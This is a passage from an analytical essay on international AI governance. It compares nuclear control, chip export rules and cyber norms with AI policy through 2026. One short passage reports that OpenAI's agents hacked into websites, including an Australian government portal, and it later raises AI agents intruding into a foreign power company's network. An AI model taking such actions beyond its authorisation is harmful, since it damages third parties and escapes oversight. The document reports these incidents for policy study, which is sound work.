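None of the new bodies can inspect a laboratory, stop a training run or punish a company. The panel and the scientific report give governments better information, which may make a stronger agreement easier to negotiate later. But states proposed international control of nuclear energy in 1946 and settled for inspections eleven years later, so they may never get as far as inspections for AI, where they have begun with discussion.

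### The calls to slow down in 2026

Demands for stronger measures grew in 2026 as AI systems caused more alarming incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories reported similar incidents.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" was among the calls for slower development that July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. The companies' voluntary measures are separate from international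 control, which requires governments to act.

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council about the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press. The Council could in principle create a strong agency, since its decisions can bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members could block it, including the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

Baruch spent much of his effort in 1946 trying to remove the veto from atomic matters. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the issue unimportant, because the only real response to a serious violation would be the threat of war, whatever the voting rules. For AI, the veto matters earlier, because a permanent member could use it to stop the UN Security Council from creating an agency at all.

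On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred term for AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he has repeatedly warned that wide-reaching international governance could hold the country back in its race with China.

*US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) quotes Trump calling superintelligence the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, which is close to the comparison CNAS preferred in 2018. He conceded that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

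Xi Jinping publicly took the opposite position. He had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he appealed to Trump for cooperation on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The roles have therefore reversed since 1946, when the country with the lead proposed international control and its rival refused. In 2026 the United States led in AI and rejected global rules, while China asked for them. China's request does not show that it would accept inspectors. Xi has asked for shared rules, which is much less than offering to open Chinese laboratories to foreign officials. A government also risks little by calling for cooperation when it expects a refusal, and historians think Gromyko's plan was made largely for propaganda.

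### The verdicts

Politicians, officials and company leaders have clearly considered radical ideas for governing AI. A UN advisory body discussed an international agency, Guterres favoured one, and the heads of two leading laboratories took their concerns to the Security Council. This is enough to support Allen and Chan's first lesson, that governments will consider extraordinary measures, but the lesson is so loose that hardly anything could have contradicted it.

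Zaidi and Dafoe made a stronger claim, that a government may adopt such a plan as official policy in the right circumstances. The United States did so in 1946, while it was the only country with the bomb. No leading AI power has offered to place its frontier models under an international authority, even after the incidents of 2026. This does not necessarily refute the claim, which Zaidi and Dafoe tied to a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world affairs. The verdict is "not yet tested", because AI has not yet caused an event comparable to Hiroshima.

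That defence needs a time limit, or it could excuse any outcome. Baruch presented his plan ten months after Hiroshima, so if an AI disaster caused comparable alarm and no leading government proposed international control within about a year, the claim would have failed.

As expected, states did not enact international control, and by early December 2026 no international body had authority over frontier AI. The expected cause was a rival's fear that a plan would lock in another country's lead. That explanation has not been tested, because no leading power has made an offer for a rival to refuse. The United States stayed out to protect its own lead.

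Allen and Chan's first lesson, taken as a whole, narrowly held because of the American order against Anthropic and the Chinese rules on releasing AI services. The lack of an international agency does not count against them, since they predicted that some governments would act without saying they would act together.

Readers did not need a nuclear case study to predict that states would not create a strong AI agency. When Zaidi and Dafoe published their paper in March 2021, the United States had recently left both the nuclear deal with Iran and a missile treaty with Russia, so an attentive newspaper reader would have doubted that it would let foreign inspectors into its most valuable companies. The main reason for caution about this argument is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, under which international inspectors visit commercial plants, including American and Chinese ones. But the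 major armies had little use for gas by 1993, while their governments place great value on AI.

The Baruch Plan case study suggests that states negotiating controls on AI would have trouble agreeing on who discloses what first, that inspections could expose the facilities a state wants to protect, and that officials might support a plan only while it required no sacrifice from them. Zaidi and Dafoe warned against treating the outcome of a single case as the main evidence, and recommended studying how decisions were made. People who cite the case only to show that such plans fail are relying on the part of the history that Zaidi and Dafoe trusted least. The observations about disclosure and inspection could prove more valuable, but governments have not yet negotiated over AI in enough detail to test them.

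## Export controls and chips as a controllable input

By December 2026 no international body could inspect data centres, but the United States had spent four years trying to control who could buy the chips used in them. A British export that helped to arm a rival and the controls on nuclear bomb material both shape the debate about whether this can work.

### The Nene engine and enriched uranium

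In 1946 Clement Attlee's government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union the Nene, one of the most powerful jet engines of the time, on the understanding that the Soviets would not use it for military purposes. Soviet designers, who had been working with weaker captured German engines, copied the Nene and put the copies into the MiG-15. Some of the US Navy jets that fought the MiG-15 over Korea also used the Nene, which an American company made under licence.

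Allen and Chan used the sale to illustrate their third lesson, that a government must both promote and restrain commerce in a dual-use technology. The sale shows that an export can speed up a rival's progress, though nobody knows by how much, since Soviet engineers would probably have built a good engine eventually.

The Nene case also fits chips imperfectly. A skilled workshop can take an engine apart, measure the pieces and learn to make them. Taking apart an advanced chip helps much less, because making one requires machines that only a few companies can build. A country that buys chips gets their computing power without learning how to produce more, so chipmaking equipment is a closer equivalent of the Nene engine.

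Nuclear controls work by restricting who can get scarce material. The principles of a simple bomb have been public for decades, but a country also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. To make highly enriched uranium, it has to mine ore, refine it into a powder called yellowcake and then enrich it, usually in thousands of centrifuges. Uranium for a bomb must be enriched much further than uranium for power stations.

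Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors verify nuclear arms control. States declare their nuclear material and where they keep it, and inspectors measure it on site. To find secret plants, inspectors depend on tips from national intelligence agencies. The early system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections, governments gave inspectors wider powers. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system.

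### From uranium to chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, carried this logic over to AI. A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why governments could control them:

- Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large building that uses a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it.
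- A seller can refuse to hand over a chip.
- Officials can count chips and measure their performance.
- Very few companies make them, and some steps in the supply chain have only one supplier.

Chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in that fewer manufacturers make them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, restricts dual-use items that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

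Sastry and colleagues compare chips to centrifuges, saying that a chip processes data much as a centrifuge processes uranium, whereas people often compare chips to uranium itself.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Centrifuges | Advanced chips |
| What the equipment processes | Uranium | Data |
| Plant | Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Product | Highly enriched uranium | A trained model |
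| Physical traces | Radiation, and particles that drift from the plant | Large buildings and heavy power use, but nothing from a single chip |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Almost free |

Enforcement matters more for chips than for uranium because a bomb uses up its uranium, while a smuggled chip, like a smuggled centrifuge, keeps working for years. Nuclear controls have also been weakest on centrifuges. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

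Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that the nuclear comparison has limits. Chips emit no radiation, so customs officers and inspectors cannot track them as they track nuclear material. A larger problem is that anyone with moderate skill can run a published model without paying for its training, whereas a country with a published bomb design still has to build the bomb. Better chips and algorithms also keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. They concluded that controls on computing power might determine when others gain a capability, but not whether they do.

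Baker added that centrifuges scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from a distance, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Baker was cautiously optimistic about treaties on the largest training runs, if engineers first develop ways to check how chips have been used without exposing a company's secrets. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so Baker advised governments to start with a limited system that they could extend later.

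That optimism concerned agreements that states join willingly, which American chip controls are not. Nearly all states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. China has made no such promise about AI and gets nothing for going without chips, so it has a strong reason to find other suppliers. Sastry and colleagues had warned that the controls would encourage a supply chain without American parts.

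### The premise that AI would be cheap and hard to see

Controlling an input works only if the technology needs a great deal of it. In 2017 Allen and Chan doubted that AI would meet this condition. They thought AI could be cheap and expected its development to leave "few if any physical markers", unlike nuclear technology, which needs mines, reactors and enrichment plants.

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, ranks xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest operating AI data centre. Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon campus beside the nuclear plant that powers it to argue that outsiders can detect and monitor both.

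A large AI data centre is easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, because a centrifuge hall that could supply a bomb or two a year fits inside an ordinary industrial building and uses little electricity. Epoch AI finds data centres using satellite images and building permits, and intelligence agencies can do this at least as well. These sources are good evidence of a site's scale, but they show little about whether its chips are training a model or serving an existing one.

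The premise about cost also fared poorly for training, as the largest technology companies' spending on data centres showed. Sastry and colleagues cited a projection that, if trends continued, training one leading system would cost about 2.2% of American GDP by 2032, similar to the annual cost of the Apollo programme.

Other parts of AI did stay cheap. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and running one copy takes far less computing power than training the model, although serving millions of users still takes a data centre. Imitation by distillation is also cheap, because a developer trains a model on a better model's answers and gains part of its ability without paying for the original research. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.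 Anthropic is a competitor and supports chip controls, so it had reasons to publicise the case.

The premise was therefore wrong about building frontier AI but right about copying and using it. CNAS had drawn this distinction in 2018. Allen and Chan wrongly assumed that the most powerful AI would cost as little as the narrow systems of 2017, some of which a graduate student could build.

### Four years of chip rules

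On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The rule identified restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded by making versions for China, including the H800, that exchanged data more slowly but calculated just as fast.

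The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule a year later. BIS replaced the connection test with one for performance density, or computing power relative to a chip's size. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that this was meant to stop buyers from getting round the limit by combining many smaller chips. BIS also extended the controls to about 40 countries and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. BIS had seen Chinese entities use third countries to obtain restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

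Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much weaker for training but useful for running models. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* described the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and hindering its chip industry. Delay is easier to achieve than denial, which affects how we should judge the controls.

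The AI Diffusion Rule, issued a week before Joe Biden left office in January 2025, was the most ambitious version of these controls. Eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them. All other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced limits on total computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared the system to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. The rule also covered the weights, or trained numerical values, of the most advanced models, in an attempt to control the product as well as the equipment.

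Companies never had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it would not enforce it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS kept the older controls on China and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking American law.

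Policy on direct sales to China changed just as quickly. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. By August the administration had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, for a 25% share, and in January 2026 BIS began considering licences for it case by case. These sales had not become a large business by August 2026. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia still assumed no data centre revenue from China in its forecast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates* (2026).

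The changes revived the argument over the Nene. Opponents of the H200 sales argued, as Allen and Chan had, that a government should not sell a rival the means to build better weapons. Supporters, including Nvidia, argued that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would remain dependent on American technology, whereas a ban would create a market for Huawei. The comparison with the Nene favours the supporters, because the Soviet Union bought engines to learn how to make them, and no buyer of an H200 can do that. But China would remain dependent only if it kept buying, and Beijing's discouragement of the H20 suggests that it wants its own chips whatever Washington sells.

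### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could legally rent them. BIS had long advised that a company renting out computing power exported nothing, because the chips stayed where they were. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies rented chips this way in several countries, including some in Southeast Asia.

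Chinese companies were large customers for foreign cloud and data centre capacity. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded when the diffusion rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was among the biggest cloud customers of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

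On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule meant to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, put the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

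That is a low limit for training. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800 chips for about two months. That cluster was nearly three times the threshold, so a company renting an equivalent one abroad would now need its supplier or data centre to obtain a licence. The rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A company might still rent several hundred chips from each of many separate data centres, which would work well for running a large model but would be awkward for training one, because training needs closely connected chips.

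The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies, and tightens controls on the factories that make and package chips. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will decide on licences case by case. The rule's effect therefore depends on how many it grants. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

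In the same document, BIS formally abolished the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American rules therefore reached further into the use of chips than ever before, but no standing rule controlled the export of models trained on those chips.

### Whether the controls worked

The expectation about input control would hold if developers without free access to the best chips fell clearly behind because they lacked chips, and fail if they matched the best models anyway. Four years is a fair time to allow, since the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted from 1945 to 1949.

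Chip smuggling is hard to measure. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that middle figure is right, the chips would need roughly 200 megawatts of power, about a fifth of what Colossus 2 uses, and they probably went to many buyers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

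The evidence on Chinese models is better. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about four months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. On an index of general ability from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the leading American model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 in late September 2026. The leading open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3, according to Xiaomi (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series*, 2026).

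A lag of a few months probably understates the American lead. Epoch compares released models, and in 2026 American companies withheld some of their strongest systems or sold them only to selected customers. Distillation also raises a follower's test scores more than its ability to produce the next advance. A shortage of chips may have less effect on a model's quality, which benchmarks measure, than on how many people can use it and how many experiments its developers can run.

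The case that the controls worked starts with how Chinese companies behaved. They smuggled chips, rented them abroad and redesigned their methods to save computing power, which few companies would have done if they had enough chips at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's success is also weaker evidence against the controls than American investors assumed in January 2025, because the company trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could sell legally until BIS changed the rule. On this view, the controls have slowed Chinese developers despite their gaps, and closing the gaps would slow them more.

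The sceptics' best evidence is that the gap between Chinese and American developers did not clearly grow. If chips were decisive, it should have widened each year as American companies installed better hardware, yet estimates since 2023 put it at months throughout. American companies also began with more money and experience, so a similar gap might have existed without the controls. The controls also gave Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers a protected market, and scarcity may have pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which they published.

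Neither side can show what would have happened without the controls, just as nobody can say how long the Soviet Union would have needed to build its own jet engine. The controls have also rarely stayed the same for more than a year, so there has been no steady policy to evaluate.

The expectation held in part. The United States limited how many advanced chips Chinese companies could get, and American companies kept building the strongest models, but Chinese companies still built models within months of the best. Sastry and colleagues had made a weaker claim, that control of computing power buys time. The record fits this better, though how much time the controls bought is unknown. The November rule is too new to judge. Data centres already serving affected companies have until about mid-February 2027 to get licences.

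Allen and Chan's third lesson also held, though it was a safe one. Washington both promoted and restrained chip sales, sometimes within the same year. Their more specific warning, drawn from the Nene jet engine, has not yet been tested, because there is no public evidence that a chip sold under the relaxed rules has given China's armed forces a decisive weapon.

### Whether the United States gains from expensive AI

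Allen and Chan's fifth lesson, on how the American interest in a technology changes, implies that the United States benefits from a powerful technology while it stays expensive and complex, as stealth aircraft did, and loses as it becomes cheap, as biological weapons did.

Frontier AI has so far followed the same pattern as stealth technology. Only a few companies, most of them American, can afford the largest training runs, and they have kept their lead as costs rose. This is consistent with the lesson but doesn't prove it, because the United States also had the researchers and the largest technology companies before training became so expensive.

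On 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 suggested that companies could build strong models for much less money, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, then a record for one day. Investors seemed to share the view that American companies profit from high costs. But the shares recovered within months, and demand for chips kept rising. Cheaper AI spreads to more countries, as cheaper bombs would, but it also attracts more customers, many of whom buy from American companies. Allen and Chan could not have seen this effect in their two examples, which were military technologies with few customers.

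American policy has both restricted and encouraged the spread of AI. Chip controls make it more expensive for China to build a frontier model. But the administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, and in November 2026 BIS gave up its control on model weights. Both steps work against keeping AI costly for others. The administration argued that American technology would become the standard if the world built on American open models.

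The claim that the United States gains from high costs therefore fits the race to build the strongest models but not the market for using them. The other half of the lesson, that the United States would turn to restraint once a dangerous technology became cheap, has not yet been tested. It would fail if open-weight models gave small groups a serious means of mass harm and Washington kept encouraging their release. That test may come soon. If the lag Epoch measured in May held through the year, then by about October open-weight models matched Fable 5, one of the models Washington suspended in June. No export order could withdraw copies people had already downloaded.

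## Norms and confidence-building on the model of cyber diplomacy

Chip controls depend on a government's power to refuse export licences, but no government has comparable power over a rival's hackers or military software. For hacking, governments turned to voluntary promises, and several researchers expected them to do the same for AI.

### The UN norms on hacking

In 2004 the UN convened its first Group of Governmental Experts on the security of information networks. These groups had 15 to 25 members, each from a different country, and could publish only what every member accepted. The first group failed to agree on a report, but later groups succeeded in 2010, 2013 and 2015, according to the European Society of International Law's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. In 2013 the experts affirmed that international law, and especially the UN Charter,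 applies to cyberspace.

The 2015 report contained eleven voluntary norms. The 20 governments that agreed to it included the United States, Russia, China and Israel (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). They accepted that a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or attack the emergency teams that repair networks. They also agreed that states should help, when asked, against attacks coming from their own territory, and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. Hollis and Finnemore (2017) wrote in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* that states and others were increasingly treating norms as the "policy tool of choice" in this field.

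On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by the report, according to a later UN text in the Cyber Policy Portal. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia was one of the 20 governments that had agreed to the norms. The foundation ICT4Peace considered the norm on critical infrastructure the most important of the eleven. It had hoped that UN consensus would lead states to respect the norm, but its *Disconnects in state cyber behaviour* describes continuing signs that they did not.

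The next group of experts ended in June 2017 without a report. The Cipher Brief lists three disputes that blocked consensus: how international law applies to cyber operations, whether the right of self-defence covers them, and whether states may use countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts in response to another state's breach of the law). *Back to Square One*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, reports that Russia, China and Cuba were opposed. The Cuban delegate feared "legitimising cyber war", and a Russian official said that states first needed reliable ways to identify an attacker. The centre's analysis suggests that the 2015 group succeeded partly because it avoided spelling out these points.

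This failure led some observers to give up on the method. *The UN GGE is dead*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, argued against the belief that diplomatic consensus can shape how states behave in cyberspace. But the process recovered. In 2021 two UN groups, one of them open to every member state, reaffirmed the eleven norms, and in July 2025 member states agreed to create a permanent forum on the subject. The norms spread from 20 governments to the whole UN membership within six years, while attacks on infrastructure continued.

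### The 2015 understanding between Obama and Xi

A promise between two governments is a better test of behaviour. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping declared that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that China signed a similar deal with Britain a month later, and that the G20 countries accepted the norm that November. American and Chinese officials also discussed a hotline, which the Chinese police ministry said was running by August 2016.

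Mussington (2015) pointed out in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement* that the agreement had no way to verify compliance. Private security firms partly filled the gap, because data theft leaves traces on the victim's network. The American firm FireEye examined 182 intrusions into American targets by 72 Chinese groups. A *Lawfare* article argued that by demonstrating the decline in intrusions, such firms could encourage states to keep their word.

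FireEye's figures show a large fall in active Chinese operations, but roughly two-thirds of it came before the two presidents made their agreement. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* puts the number at more than 60 in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015 and about two dozen around the time of the summit, after which it dropped to a handful.

Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports that FireEye gave several causes for the decline: Xi had been reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control, researchers had exposed many Chinese operations, and the United States had indicted five Chinese officers. Segal adds that in the weeks before the summit Washington hinted at sanctions against Chinese people and companies that profited from the thefts. He also warns that the hackers may have become harder to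 detect or moved to other targets. The Russian security firm Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* describes a theory that purely commercial theft was never a priority for China's central government, which would have made it easy to give up. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* argues there was no sign that China had come to see private firms as illegitimate targets. In The Cipher Brief's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Warren Harold of RAND reported a widespread suspicion that the change in China's behavior was a temporary shift in tactics.

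By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its 2015 commitment on commercial hacking. The US trade representative concluded that such hacking had continued, although the cyber expert James Lewis told Inside Cybersecurity that most people thought the deal was holding. An industry source told the publication that observable theft had "decreased but not gone away", which may be the fairest summary. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and officials said that China had violated the commitment.

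The understanding is still the best evidence that a voluntary promise can accompany a real change in behaviour. It helped that the promise was narrow, that victims could detect breaches, and that the United States had threatened to punish violations. Civil society groups that met in 2021 stressed the need to respond to violations, and the Association for Progressive Communications wrote in its report on their discussion that cyber norms do not work unless states and others call out breaches.

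### From hacking to AI

The proposal to treat AI the same way had several sources. Hollis and Finnemore wrote about cybersecurity. So did Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, who argued in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (2018) that norms can restrain states because violating them damages a state's reputation. In 2019, Maas made the connection to military AI, drawing mainly on nuclear history.

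The most detailed proposal is Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability*, which CNAS published in January 2021. They thought that AI could cause accidents and misunderstandings between armed forces even if no government wanted a war, and they listed confidence-building measures that rivals could adopt without a treaty. Governments could publish how they test military AI, promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, mark autonomous vehicles so that others can recognise them, or keep those vehicles out of certain areas. They also suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for manoeuvring near each other.

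The main precedents were from the Cold War, and cyber diplomacy was a more recent example of the same approach. AI is closer to cyber in one respect, because both rely on software, which cannot be seen the way a warship can. The agreement on incidents at sea could work because each captain saw what the other ship did.

The expectation is that states unable to agree on a treaty will adopt voluntary norms and confidence-building measures, that more states, including the leading powers, will join over time, and that the norms will change how governments or companies act. UN diplomats needed eleven years, from 2004 to 2015, to produce the cyber norms. Eleven years from Horowitz and Scharre's study would be 2032, so a setback in the first few years cannot refute the claims that the norms will spread and change behavior, just as the failure of 2017 did not end the cyber process.

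### Declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action". It committed them to little beyond further discussion and the general principle that armed forces should use AI responsibly and in line with international law.

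At the same meeting the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Horowitz had by then joined the Pentagon, where he worked on its policy for autonomous systems. Governments that endorse the declaration undertake to:

- review whether military AI complies with international law;
- have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses;
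- define clearly what each system is for and test it throughout its life;
- train the people who use it;
- build in the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Like the cyber norms, these undertakings are voluntary and general. A government can judge for itself whether it has kept them, and the declaration creates no inspections or penalties. The February version also included a provision on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but American officials removed that provision before publishing the final text in November 2023.

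By late 2024 the State Department listed 58 endorsing states, most of them American allies and partners. Neither China nor Russia had joined. Representatives of the endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and started working groups, so the declaration led to some practical exchange among governments that already largely agreed.

The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific "blueprint for action", which sixty-one states endorsed, including the United States, but China declined to endorse. The blueprint called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and two months later Xi accepted almost the same commitment in his meeting with Biden. China may have been more willing to make this commitment directly to the United States than to endorse a text drafted by other governments, though Beijing gave no such explanation.

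The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants limits but fears being the only one to accept them. Delegates also mentioned uncertainty about relations between the United States and its European allies.

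| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Wrote and endorsed it | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, September 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The number of states supporting the REAIM texts fell by more than 40% between 2024 and 2026, and the most powerful governments left first. After the cyber norms, by contrast, the number of supporting states grew, and Russia, China and the United States all stayed in the UN process despite their disputes. The count is an imperfect measure, because the texts became more specific and a government that refused the 2026 declaration might still follow most of it. But a norm that the two leading countries in military AI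 do not support has little chance of governing how armed forces use AI.

It is even harder to show that any of these texts changed what armed forces do. The Political Declaration largely restated rules the Pentagon already applied, including its directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, so the United States had to change little to comply. Smaller states may have gained more, since some had no policy on military AI and could adopt the American one, but endorsing the declaration doesn't by itself show that they did.

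Outsiders also have no data on military AI comparable to FireEye's data on Chinese hacking. Companies can detect and report thefts that violate the 2015 promise, but if an army skips a legal review or tests a targeting program poorly, its rivals will probably never find out. States broke the cyber norms on power grids even though breaches were visible, and a norm on military AI would have to work with less information about violations.

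Governments did adopt voluntary norms on military AI, as expected. The claims that these norms would spread and gain force have until 2032 to come true, but the first five years went badly. Washington and Beijing both rejected the third REAIM text, which is worse than a disagreement over wording like the one that stopped the UN experts in 2017.

### The American and Chinese AI channel

The United States and China moved closer to the kind of confidence-building measure that Horowitz and Scharre had recommended, while the multilateral declarations lost support. Their officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. An American official quoted by TechCentral before the meeting said that the two sides did not "see eye to eye" on many AI topics but that communication about critical risks could make the world safer. A month later, Ruhl (2024) drew on earlier hotlines between rivals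 to propose a dedicated line in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*.

Interest returned in May 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during Trump's visit to China that the two governments were negotiating protocols to prevent the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, according to OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026). Both governments were concerned about people outside government getting hold of advanced models. *Agentic AI is just it*, in the newsletter techletters, attributed the talk of a hotline to models like Anthropic's Mythos, which can find software flaws. It listed four subjects that a channel might cover: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous military systems, non-state actors whom AI makes much more dangerous, and misattribution, in which someone uses a model to fake an attack by a state.

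Trump and Xi agreed to create the channel in Washington that September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two governments' similar accounts together. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese account kept "AI".

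The difference in names is trivial, but neither government's account defined an incident. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the real questions were whether the text covered a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Those details decide whether an official who discovers that an AI agent has entered a foreign power company's network will call. The official needs to know that this counts as an incident and that the person answering can understand the report.

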